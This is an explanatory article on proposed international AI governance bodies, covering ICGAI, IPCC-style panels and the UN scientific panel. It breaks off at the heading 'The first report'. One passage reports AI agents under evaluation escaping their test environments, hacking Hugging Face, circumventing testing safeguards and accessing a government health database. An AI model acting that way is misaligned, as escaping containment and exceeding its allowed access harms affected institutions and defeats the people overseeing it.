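# International congresses, panels, assemblies and agencies proposed for governing AI

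## What an international body for AI is meant to do

International AI governance is the effort by states, companies and researchers to agree on how people build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence across borders. Since 2018 they have proposed congresses, expert panels, summits, citizens' assemblies and inspection agencies. Some of these now exist, some were greatly scaled back in negotiation, and others were never created. Their supporters agree that no country can manage AI alone, and disagree mostly about what an international body should do.

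### Why one country's rules fall short

Companies sell the same models almost everywhere. UN News (2026) reported in July that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and a small number of models serve most of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A hospital or bank in any other country that builds on one of these models relies on testing done under another country's law, if any law required testing. A fault in the model can appear in every product built on it.

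Harm from AI crosses borders as easily as AI products do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, cites systems that could already reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write malicious software. A state can forbid such uses at home and still suffer an attack that someone prepared abroad with a foreign model. For that reason, Ho and colleagues doubted that national regulation would control the risks even inside the country that passed it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that well-governed states also remain exposed through the data flows, infrastructure and supply chains they share with other countries.

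An international body is also meant to ease rivalry between countries by giving each some assurance that the others are taking similar precautions. Suppose one country requires six months of safety tests and its competitor requires none. The first country's companies lose six months, some may move abroad to escape the rule (regulatory arbitrage), and the competitor still releases untested models. Both countries might prefer that both test, but neither wants to go first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster rivals.

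Researchers outside the West also reason this way. A group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge reached much the same conclusion in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025): individual countries struggle to constrain AI, and none can escape its effects.

Not every AI problem needs an international answer. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules, and can take years of talks between governments with different values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these drawbacks and leaves open where coordination is worth them. A city probably doesn't need a treaty to set rules for cameras in its own schools. The case for coordination is strongest where a failure in one country would hurt people in another,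 or where fear of a rival stops a government from acting.

### Meetings and institutions

Proposals for such a body come in two basic forms. A convening is a meeting or series of meetings held to reach shared positions, and it has no permanent staff or powers of its own. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose leaders meet every year, works as a convening. A standing body, such as the World Health Organization, is a permanent institution with a mandate, members, a budget and a secretariat that does its daily work.

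Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI instruments and institutions from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a separate budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. The British-led summit of 2023 got 2, and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies, got 4. China's proposed organisation got 1 because its founders had not yet settled who would fund it or make its decisions. The score measures formal structure rather than usefulness, but it is a good way to check how much structure a newly announced "organisation" has.

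A government can call a summit within months, but the next host can drop its agenda just as quickly. A standing body lasts beyond any one host and builds up expertise. Before founding one, however, states must agree on funding and voting rights, which are often the issues that divide them most.

### The six functions

By 2023 there were already many proposed designs. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorted forty-nine proposals into seven models, Ho and colleagues listed eight functions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) used four broad categories. Six jobs recur often enough to form a common list.

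The least intrusive task for an international body is to build scientific agreement. A panel of experts assesses the evidence and tells governments what it knows and how sure it is, but leaves the decisions and rules to them. Ho and colleagues proposed such a panel, the Commission on Frontier AI, to study the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They expected it to struggle with the lack of research on future risks and with political pressure on its findings.

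An international body could also set standards for AI, which might fix how to measure a model's abilities or which tests must come before release. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for common standards of roughly this kind in September 2026. Toys already have such standards. They are tested against an agreed list of dangers before they reach shops, and a factory that passes can sell in many countries. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, compared AI with toys in July 2026 and complained that AI had reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them.

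A standard is worth little without verification, which means checking by inspection, records or technical means that a state or company does what it has promised. Proposals cover verification in great detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements that specify how they would be verified or enforced, and a single source, by Scher and Thiergart, lists up to a hundred measures. Practice was far behind in 2023, when Ho and colleagues surveyed existing bodies and found early work on standards but little oversight or certification.

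Sharing incident reports requires less of states. When two aircraft come too close, the pilots report it, and other crews can learn from the mistake. AI has no worldwide equivalent, and the Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* names the lack of a comprehensive international register as one of the main gaps. To create one, governments and companies first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, proposed a common definition and a shared reporting system to the Security Council at the same September meeting.

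Poorer countries tend to care more about a fifth job, which is spreading the benefits of AI. Ho and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative that would obtain advanced models for countries that could not otherwise afford them, much as the Gavi partnership supplies vaccines to low-income countries. Access to a model helps little without electricity, data and trained people, so the job soon expands to include education and infrastructure. Sharing models also creates a security risk, because a system that helps design medicines may also help design poisons.

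The last function is joint research, which lets participants share the cost of resources they could not each afford. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that safety work requires. Companies would have to open their models to the project, and it might draw good people away from the laboratories where the risks arise.

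These jobs can conflict, because sharing technology widely makes it harder to restrict access to prevent misuse. They can also help each other. Ho and colleagues cautiously suggest that a share in the benefits could persuade states to accept monitoring they would otherwise refuse.

### Rules, speed and overlap

An international body can record what its members agree in soft law or in a binding agreement. Soft law consists of standards, principles and pledges that set expectations but nobody can enforce in court. A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties for the states that join it. Soft law is quicker to write but easier to ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. More than forty AI frameworks and ethical guidelines exist around the world, according to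 UN India's *AI explained*, and hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

Treaties have the opposite weakness. They can fall behind the technology they govern, which is called the pacing problem. It is serious for AI because the best models improve from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and negotiate. Compute thresholds show how a rule can become outdated. These rules apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Legislators assumed that more training meant a more capable model, but developers then learned to improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. A model below the threshold may now do what only a model above it could do when legislators chose the number.

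Policymakers want reliable data before they regulate AI, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it. The UN's scientific panel calls this an "evidence dilemma".

Any new international body for AI would join many that already exist. Scholars of international relations use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single authority above them. Guey and colleagues trace the term to Raustiala and Victor, who introduced it in 2004, and cite a later inventory of more than a hundred AI institutions, concentrated in Europe and with little division of tasks among them. This overlap may be partly useful, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues weighed that advantage against the drawbacks of fragmentation.

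### Four models that proposals borrow from

Most designs for AI start from an institution that exists in some other field, and four names come up again and again.

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses what scientists know about the climate and leaves policy to governments.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear energy, inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) summarises its work.
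- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, pools the money and equipment of its member states for experiments in particle physics.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets worldwide standards for civil aviation, which national authorities then apply.

The nuclear comparison attracts the most criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and collects the objections. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because researchers learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a set of case studies, concludes that finding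 the best analogy matters less than working out which functions AI needs. That seems right, since none of the four does all six jobs.

### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

The entries up to 2025 are based mainly on lists compiled by Guey and colleagues and by the World Internet Conference. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) describes the origin of the two newest UN bodies.

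- **2018:** Academics propose an International Congress for the Governance of AI; France and Canada plan an intergovernmental panel.
- **2019:** The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopts its AI Principles.
- **2020:** The Global Partnership on AI grows out of the French-Canadian plan.
- **2021:** UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopts a recommendation on AI ethics.
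- **October 2023:** Guterres forms a High-Level Advisory Body on AI.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **2024:** The Council of Europe adopts a binding convention on AI.
- **September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- **July 2025:** China proposes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel (the UN Panel) and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
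- **July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **September 2026:** The Security Council holds a meeting on the risks of frontier AI.
- **December 2026:** The next Global Dialogue is five months away, in New York.

### How the subject reached heads of government

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Panel published its assessment on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, and the United Nations announced the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal issued by a group of national leaders the same day, cites AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". The Center on International Cooperation's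 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that two days later the Security Council took up the danger of losing control of such systems, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

In that week's General Debate, the annual round of national statements to the Assembly, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) attributes the count to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, who also said that more delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights. The choice of starting point slightly exaggerates the rise, because the debate of September 2022 took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Speakers who raised AI also did not necessarily support a new institution. The United States and China, which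 develop most of the leading models, remained divided over whether AI needs global guardrails, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

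## The International Congress for the Governance of AI, 2018 to 2021

The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) was an early attempt to coordinate separate efforts to govern AI. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-partisan institute in New York, convened it with the World Technology Network, a community of people who work in science and technology. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, led the project with James Clark, the network's founder. They planned a large meeting in Prague for April 2020, cancelled it because of the pandemic, and held two online sessions in the spring of 2021 instead.

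The congress was a meeting and could not make rules. Wallach told the first online session, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), that the organisers had "no illusion of legislative authority" when they chose the word "congress". They hoped the meeting would lead to a lasting body that kept track of who was governing what, an idea Wallach had been working on for years.

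### How a coordinating committee would work

Wallach developed the theory with Gary Marchant of Arizona State University's law school. To address the pacing problem, they proposed agile governance, which means quickly coordinating and revising many rules, standards and commitments instead of relying on one slow treaty.

Wallach and Marchant (2013), in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, proposed a coordinating committee for each new technology. In *Coordinating technology governance*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Marchant and Wallach (2015) compared such a committee to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together. They noted that a US presidential commission had proposed a similar body for synthetic biology, and that two scholars had proposed one for geoengineering research.

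*An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) describes the fullest version of such a committee for AI. If hospitals in many countries began to buy a diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can explain, the committee would first gather the laws, standards and voluntary programmes that apply to it. It would then look for contradictions among them and for risks that none of them covers. If it found a gap, it would warn people and invite manufacturers, hospitals, regulators and patients' groups to work out a remedy.

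Wallach and Marchant wanted the committee to ask first whether better engineering or a new social norm could solve the problem. If not, it should try soft law, such as a testing standard or a professional code, and turn to legislation last. They favoured soft law because it is faster and doesn't depend on one country's jurisdiction. The committee would also score existing programmes against their stated goals and answer questions from the press and the public.

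The original plan was for a committee in the United States. In 2016 the plan for a pilot project in AI and robotics instead started with an international committee and added national or regional ones alongside it. The international committee might recommend good practices, which poorer countries that could not write their own standards could adapt.

A coordinator depends on the goodwill of the bodies it coordinates, and Wallach and Marchant expected those bodies to be protective of their authority. The committee therefore had to leave that authority intact and offer services that the others could not provide alone. The 2018 paper does not settle who would pay for the committee, how many staff it would have, or whether governments would help run it. Wallach and Marchant wanted the participants to negotiate these questions.

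### Objections to agile governance

Wallach and Marchant conceded that nobody can enforce soft law directly, but they listed indirect ways to enforce it. The US Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for breaking public promises, which it treats as deception, so a company that publicly adopts a code for AI takes a legal risk if it ignores the code. Courts can use a private standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care, which protects firms that followed the standard and exposes those that did not to liability. Governments and large companies can refuse to buy uncertified products. Insurers can demand a risk programme before they offer cover, as some already did for firms handling nanomaterials. Funders and journals can turn away researchers who break a code.

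This is a serious answer, but it depends on national institutions for enforcement. The Trade Commission can hold a company only to promises it has made, so a developer that promises nothing escapes. The method would be much less effective in countries with weak courts and small insurance markets. Tim Clement-Jones, a member of Britain's House of Lords, told the first online session that voluntary guidelines were not enough, however widely shared. He wanted voluntary codes for low-risk uses, disclosure and compliance rules for riskier ones, and enforceable law for the riskiest. His proposal is compatible with Wallach and Marchant's model, though it would introduce hard law sooner.

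Concern about industry influence is harder to answer. In slides for a 2013 conference in Phoenix, Marchant and Wallach described a committee "mandated to avoid regulation where possible", which is what a company hoping to escape regulation would want. Wallach knew of the danger, and said in Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020), an online talk that May, that some companies had been "quite happy to stymie governance as much as they can". Companies can also dominate a forum without meaning to, as Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, pointed out in the second online session, Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021). Taking part in international forums year after year costs money and usually requires the right language, so participants with the most resources have an advantage.

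Wallach replied that companies would not want to be seen ignoring citizens once a broad group had reached a consensus. He also thought many companies expected to make their money from long-term platforms that gave some force to the values the public wanted. I give the second argument more weight than the first, because the companies would have helped to shape the consensus.

 

To widen participation, the organisers secured a matching grant from an unnamed foundation for scholarships meant to bring people from small nations, underserved communities and Indigenous populations to Prague. They also planned a training session for participants with little digital experience.

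### From New York to Prague and then online

Clark had met Wallach in 2014, when the World Technology Network gave Wallach its ethics award, and the two began organising the congress in 2018. Wallach and Marchant's 2018 paper had called for a "Global Congress" in a fairly neutral country, to be followed by a permanent committee. They gave the congress a narrow first task of writing preliminary guidelines for algorithms that nobody can fully explain. The guidelines would set out which systems needed no explanation, what tests risky ones had to pass before release, and where opaque systems should never be used. Countries outside Europe and North America could endorse or amend the practices that Western institutions had developed, and everyone would revisit the guidelines after a few years.

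The organisers held planning meetings in New York and Geneva in 2018 and 2019, some of them during the UN General Assembly. The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore offered to host the congress, but the organisers chose Prague, whose mayor supported it. The congress was set for 16 to 18 April 2020 at the National Museum. Expert workshops came first, in Delhi, London, Stanford and Brussels.

GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes the workshop held in Brussels that February. Officials from several departments of the European Commission attended, along with experts from EU member states and civil society. They suggested experiments that would combine the enforcement of hard law with the flexibility of soft law. They preferred standards from outside bodies to industry self-regulation, which they thought often failed. They also asked for working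 measures of AI's intended and unintended effects, so that governments could set clear goals and check whether a regulation had met them. Cities could serve as test sites for AI products and the rules on them. The agenda had grown a good deal since 2018, and the tracks under discussion included international security, corporate self-governance, and hard and soft law.

The organisers called off the April meeting about six weeks before it was due to open. They moved it to October 2020, but by May Wallach doubted that many people would be travelling in October. The next dates were 13 to 15 May 2021, which Digital Watch's *The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI)* still lists, but the organisers gave up on meeting in Prague and moved the programme online.

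The first session, on 23 March 2021, dealt with cooperation between existing initiatives, and the second, on 13 April, with who gets a say. The speakers disagreed about whether the world needed a new institution. Doris Leuthard, a former president of Switzerland, had served on a UN panel on digital cooperation that decided against proposing one because new organisations take so much time and money. Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. He recalled that the UN had set up an atomic energy commission in 1946 but had no working agency until 1957, and he hoped AI would not take as long. Danit Gal, a former UN technology adviser, preferred many cooperating initiatives but feared that rich countries would finish writing the rules before poorer ones could join.

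These were mostly short talks, several recorded in advance. Wallach regretted that the participants could not sit together and struggle over the issues. Digital Watch told readers to look out for future sessions, but ICGAI's *Events* lists only these two.

### Who took part and who stayed away

ICGAI names these backers, apart from the two conveners:

- **Public authority:** the City of Prague.
- **Companies and local AI groups:** the consultancy PwC, the Czech AI company GoodAI, and Prague AI.
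- **Professional and political networks:** IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards, and the Club of Madrid, whose members are former presidents and prime ministers.
- **Research and policy institutes:** the Hastings Center, the Observer Research Foundation, the Taihe Institute, and centres at Stanford, York, Toronto and Yale.
- **Foundation:** the Botnar Foundation.

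The only government on the list is a city government. China came closest to a national commitment. Wallach said in May 2020 that the Chinese had promised to attend, and that he had invited Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, to be a vice-chair. Xue Lan, who chaired China's expert committee on AI governance, spoke online in 2021. Xue supported inclusive rule-making and discussion at the UN, and objected to "small circles" of countries that shut out major AI developers.

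The Trump administration never committed itself. Wallach raised the matter with American officials at a meeting in Paris a few days before the postponement, and they were still considering it. The UN could not give the congress what he called a "flat endorsement", although senior UN officials planned to speak in Prague and one of them opened the first online session. ICGAI's *Original In-Person Event Speakers (2020)* also includes the head of Ghana's data protection commission, an official from Singapore's commission, and British parliamentarians. They could explain their governments' thinking, but being listed as speakers did not commit their governments to anything.

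Microsoft and Google sent people to expert meetings, but neither company appears among the listed speakers for Prague or the online sessions, and nor do OpenAI and DeepMind. IBM and Accenture had speakers on the Prague programme. In 2021 the best-known company represented was PwC, which advises businesses on AI. Researchers were much more eager, and ICGAI lists three of the best-known, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li, among its advisers.

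### The Global Governance Network for AI

The congress's main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI, came from the Stanford workshop of 20 to 25 experts, including academics and people from several governments, Microsoft and Google. The network took over most of the coordinating committee's work. It would map which institution was responsible for what, identify gaps, and check whether an existing body could fill them. It would also mediate impartially between groups that did not trust each other.

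The newer part of the proposal was the network's membership. Governments and large technology companies already had places to meet, so the network would add people who are affected by AI but have little say in which systems others build. Wallach wanted these groups to elect their own representatives instead of having powerful institutions choose for them. His 2021 account left open which groups would qualify and who could vote in them, which are difficult questions for a network meant to represent the whole world.

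The organisers did not insist on running the network. The World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* explains that they cared about getting the tasks done, not where. The UN was the natural place, where António Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI with members from government, business and civil society. Wallach thought this plan looked very similar to the network. He put three possibilities to the first session: strengthen the UN body, supplement it through other initiatives, or create something new if the UN's procedures got in the way. Meanwhile, according to ICGAI, the organisers supported Guterres's plan and contributed to the consultations on it.

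Wallach also suggested that the ideas behind the network had influenced the UN proposal. Some influence is likely, because members of the UN's panel on digital cooperation also sat on the congress's organising committee. But the panel had already made its recommendations before the Brussels workshop in February 2020, and the congress held its expert workshops only that winter, so the Stanford text is very unlikely to have been the source. More probably, the people who served on both bodies brought similar ideas to each.

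### Start now, enforce later

Wallach wanted to start building institutions immediately but was willing to wait a long time for them to gain legal force. In his May 2020 talk he said that the foundations of new institutions had to be laid "now", and described the congress as "first baby steps". His reasoning rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easiest to shape early, when people know least about its effects, and by the time they understand those effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Many legislators conclude that they can do little either way. Wallach thought they could try several modest measures early and build on the ones that worked.

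Wallach thought enforcement could wait because neither the leading states nor the companies would accept much of it. When a listener asked whether the congress resembled a constitutional convention, he said it was much too early for that. Governments had not even agreed on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons.

A plan for the G20, the group of major economies, shows how this would work in practice. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a brief by Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach for the Saudi presidency of 2020, proposed a permanent committee with a charter, rotating co-chairs and an observatory to give early warning of risks. Since the G20 might refuse anything so formal, the brief also proposed a voluntary forum that required no reform. Its members would meet regularly, try out procedures and eventually found the committee. The brief acknowledged several obstacles: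 large powers feared losing influence, the G20 resisted reforming itself, and big business might want to keep its informal access to leaders. The three writers placed their hopes in middle powers.

The weakness of this approach is that nothing forces the second step, so a forum can stay voluntary for as long as its strongest members prefer.

### The pandemic and the design

The pandemic hurt the Congress by taking away the face-to-face bargaining and the deadline that might have made hesitant governments decide. Wallach believed that many "bench-sitters" would have come to Prague at the last minute, which is plausible but can't be tested.

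The pandemic does not fully explain what happened to the congress. The Global Partnership on AI began work during it, in June 2020. Raja Chatila, who co-chaired one of the partnership's working groups, told the first online session that it opened with 15 countries and gained four more by the end of the year. The partnership had member governments and a secretariat hosted by the OECD, and the congress had neither advantage. Clark called the congress a "virtually all-volunteer" effort, and its organisers could not decide who the delegates would be or whom they represented. Even a well-attended meeting in Prague could not have bound a state or given the network a budget.

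Wallach recalled that very little was happening internationally when planning for the congress began. By 2020 the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the UN had all begun working on AI governance, and he and his colleagues shifted their attention to the groups those bodies left out. A successful Prague meeting would probably have endorsed the network and brought it more publicity, but the network would still have needed funding, and who would pay for it had been an open question since 2018.

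### The 2023 framework

The ideas returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government. The Carnegie Council and IEEE held expert workshops that June, which UNESCO hosted in Paris and the UN's telecommunications agency hosted in Geneva, as Carnegie Council (2023) recounts. The result was a *Framework for the International Governance of AI*. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, list its five parts:

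1. A neutral technical organisation would keep assessing which laws, standards and practices have won the widest acceptance.
2. A body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards.
3. A toolbox would help organisations assess and certify that they meet those standards.
4. Developers would keep building technical tools for auditing AI systems and reducing their risks.
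5. A Global AI Observatory would keep policymakers informed about the science and take on tasks that no other institution performs.

Only the second part needs a treaty, but the others could begin under soft law. The Carnegie Council (2023) suggested placing the observatory inside an existing neutral organisation, since a new global body would take time to set up. The observatory would publish an annual report on the state of AI, draft model laws that countries could adapt, and forecast which technologies were likely to arrive within two or three years. Much of this resembles the earlier coordinating committee, with a larger scientific role. The main change is the enforcement body, which suggests that by 2023 Wallach no longer thought coordination alone would be enough.

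Some states dismiss soft law as too weak. Wallach and colleagues replied that they would also prefer a treaty, but that the dangers were too urgent to wait for one. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948 without legal force, as an example of how states can test a commitment before making it binding.

Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) records that the framework was presented to UN agencies in July 2023 and sent in September to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, a former adviser to the congress. In October Guterres announced his High-Level Advisory Body, whose mandate included building a global scientific consensus, according to the rights groups GPD and ECNL (2024). Its members were appointed experts, which made it quite different from a network of elected representatives. The coordination that Wallach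 had wanted since 2013 remained incomplete. Anja Kaspersen, who wrote the 2023 paper with him and later worked for IEEE, said in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that "the fragments exist, but the middleware doesn't."

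## Scientific panels modelled on the climate panel

Most proposals for a scientific panel on AI take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. They copy its practice of summarising other people's research but usually leave out its best-known step, in which governments approve a summary of the science line by line.

### How the IPCC gets from studies to approved text

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments commission scientists to assess published work, and a major report goes through six stages:

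1. Experts draft an outline, and the governments approve it chapter by chapter.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists makes the selection. It chose 234 for the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change.
3. The authors read the published studies and grade their findings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.
4. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors have to answer every comment. The 2021 report drew more than 78,000.
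5. The authors condense the chapters into a summary for policymakers of a few dozen pages, and governments comment on that as well.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. A sentence stays only if the delegates reach consensus on it, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. The governments then accept the full report without rewriting it.

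In 2021 the member governments agreed in this way to the sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." Delegates can hardly dispute this at climate talks after their own governments have approved it.

The procedure is slow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

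Like the climate panel, AI panels generally rely on existing research, include experts from many parts of the world and have a rule against prescribing policy. But they don't let governments control the outline and the final wording, and they allow much less time for outside review.

### The International Panel on AI and the Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI in December 2018. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had talked of an IPCC for AI. The panel was meant to bring together scientists, companies, civil society and governments to follow the technology and its effects. The two countries hoped to launch it through the G7.

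By the end of 2019 the United States was the only G7 member holding out. The Trump administration objected that a new panel would repeat work the OECD was already doing and might lead to rules that held back American companies. Canada and France had by then renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI, and they gave it a secretariat at the OECD. The United States joined in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to answer China's use of AI against civil liberties.

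The renamed body also did a different job. Its experts split into working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and ran projects on each subject with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. But nobody in the partnership was responsible for regularly telling governments what scientists knew about AI as a whole. Even with that task, the partnership could not have spoken for both leading AI powers, because China was never a member.

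In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members of the Global Partnership on AI merged it with the OECD's AI programme. The combined group had 44 members and kept the partnership's name. The merger ended the duplication that American officials had complained about five years earlier, and left others to pursue the original idea of a scientific panel.

### The International Panel on AI Safety and Bengio's report

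Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, revived the comparison with the IPCC in the Financial Times in October 2023. With several policy experts, they proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, run by researchers instead of diplomats. It would report regularly on what AI systems could do, their risks and likely developments, and governments would decide how to respond. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time and Schmidt was investing in the industry, so both had a stake in what the panel would assess.

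No government founded that panel. Two weeks after the proposal, at the Bletchley Park summit, governments commissioned a report instead and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The encyclopaedia article *International AI Safety Report* says that 30 nations backed the commission and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, which came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit.

Participating governments nominated advisers, who commented on drafts, but the governments did not approve the text. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition issued by Britain's science ministry, gives the chair, Bengio, "ultimate responsibility" for the contents. Skipping government approval, the IPCC's slowest stage, let Bengio's team publish the interim report within about six months of the Bletchley summit. It also meant that governments had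 not endorsed the findings and could attribute any they disliked to Bengio.

The Safety Report does much of what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted, but it has no permanent institution behind it and depends on governments' continued voluntary support.

### The terms of the UN Panel

UN members promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital policy, and spent most of the following year arguing over the panel's terms. The UN General Assembly set those terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

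The resolution gives the UN Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research rather than doing their own. They must produce one summary report a year, which may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and they can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and can elect up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue.

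Oweke describes how the government plenary dropped out of the design. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague text that does not explain how the Panel should set its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, member governments set these rules.

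The negotiators also narrowed the Panel's subject. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) said the resolution "focuses on" AI outside the military. The July draft limited the Panel's own activities to "the non-military domain", and the resolution kept that wording. Under the June version, the Panel might have argued that the limit applied to the resolution and not to its research.

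### Choosing the members

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 names to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. AP (2026) reported that the UN's telecommunications agency, its technology office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 applicants. António Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

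Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. The resolution does not bar anyone for having a conflict. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. These four probably know things about frontier AI that an academic would struggle to learn, but they also help to assess an industry that pays them.

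### The vote of February 2026

The resolution had passed without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. On 12 February the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" the technology. According to AP, she also said that the Trump administration would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments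 might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent way" in which the Panel's members had been chosen.

The criticism that the Panel regulates is weak, because the Panel can neither make nor recommend rules. The complaint about how its members were selected is stronger. UN offices screened the applications, Guterres chose the names, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a state that objected to one person had to vote against all 40 or abstain.

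Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel and joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member. Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov had close links with state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

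Some supporters attached conditions. Britain asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue".

### The first report

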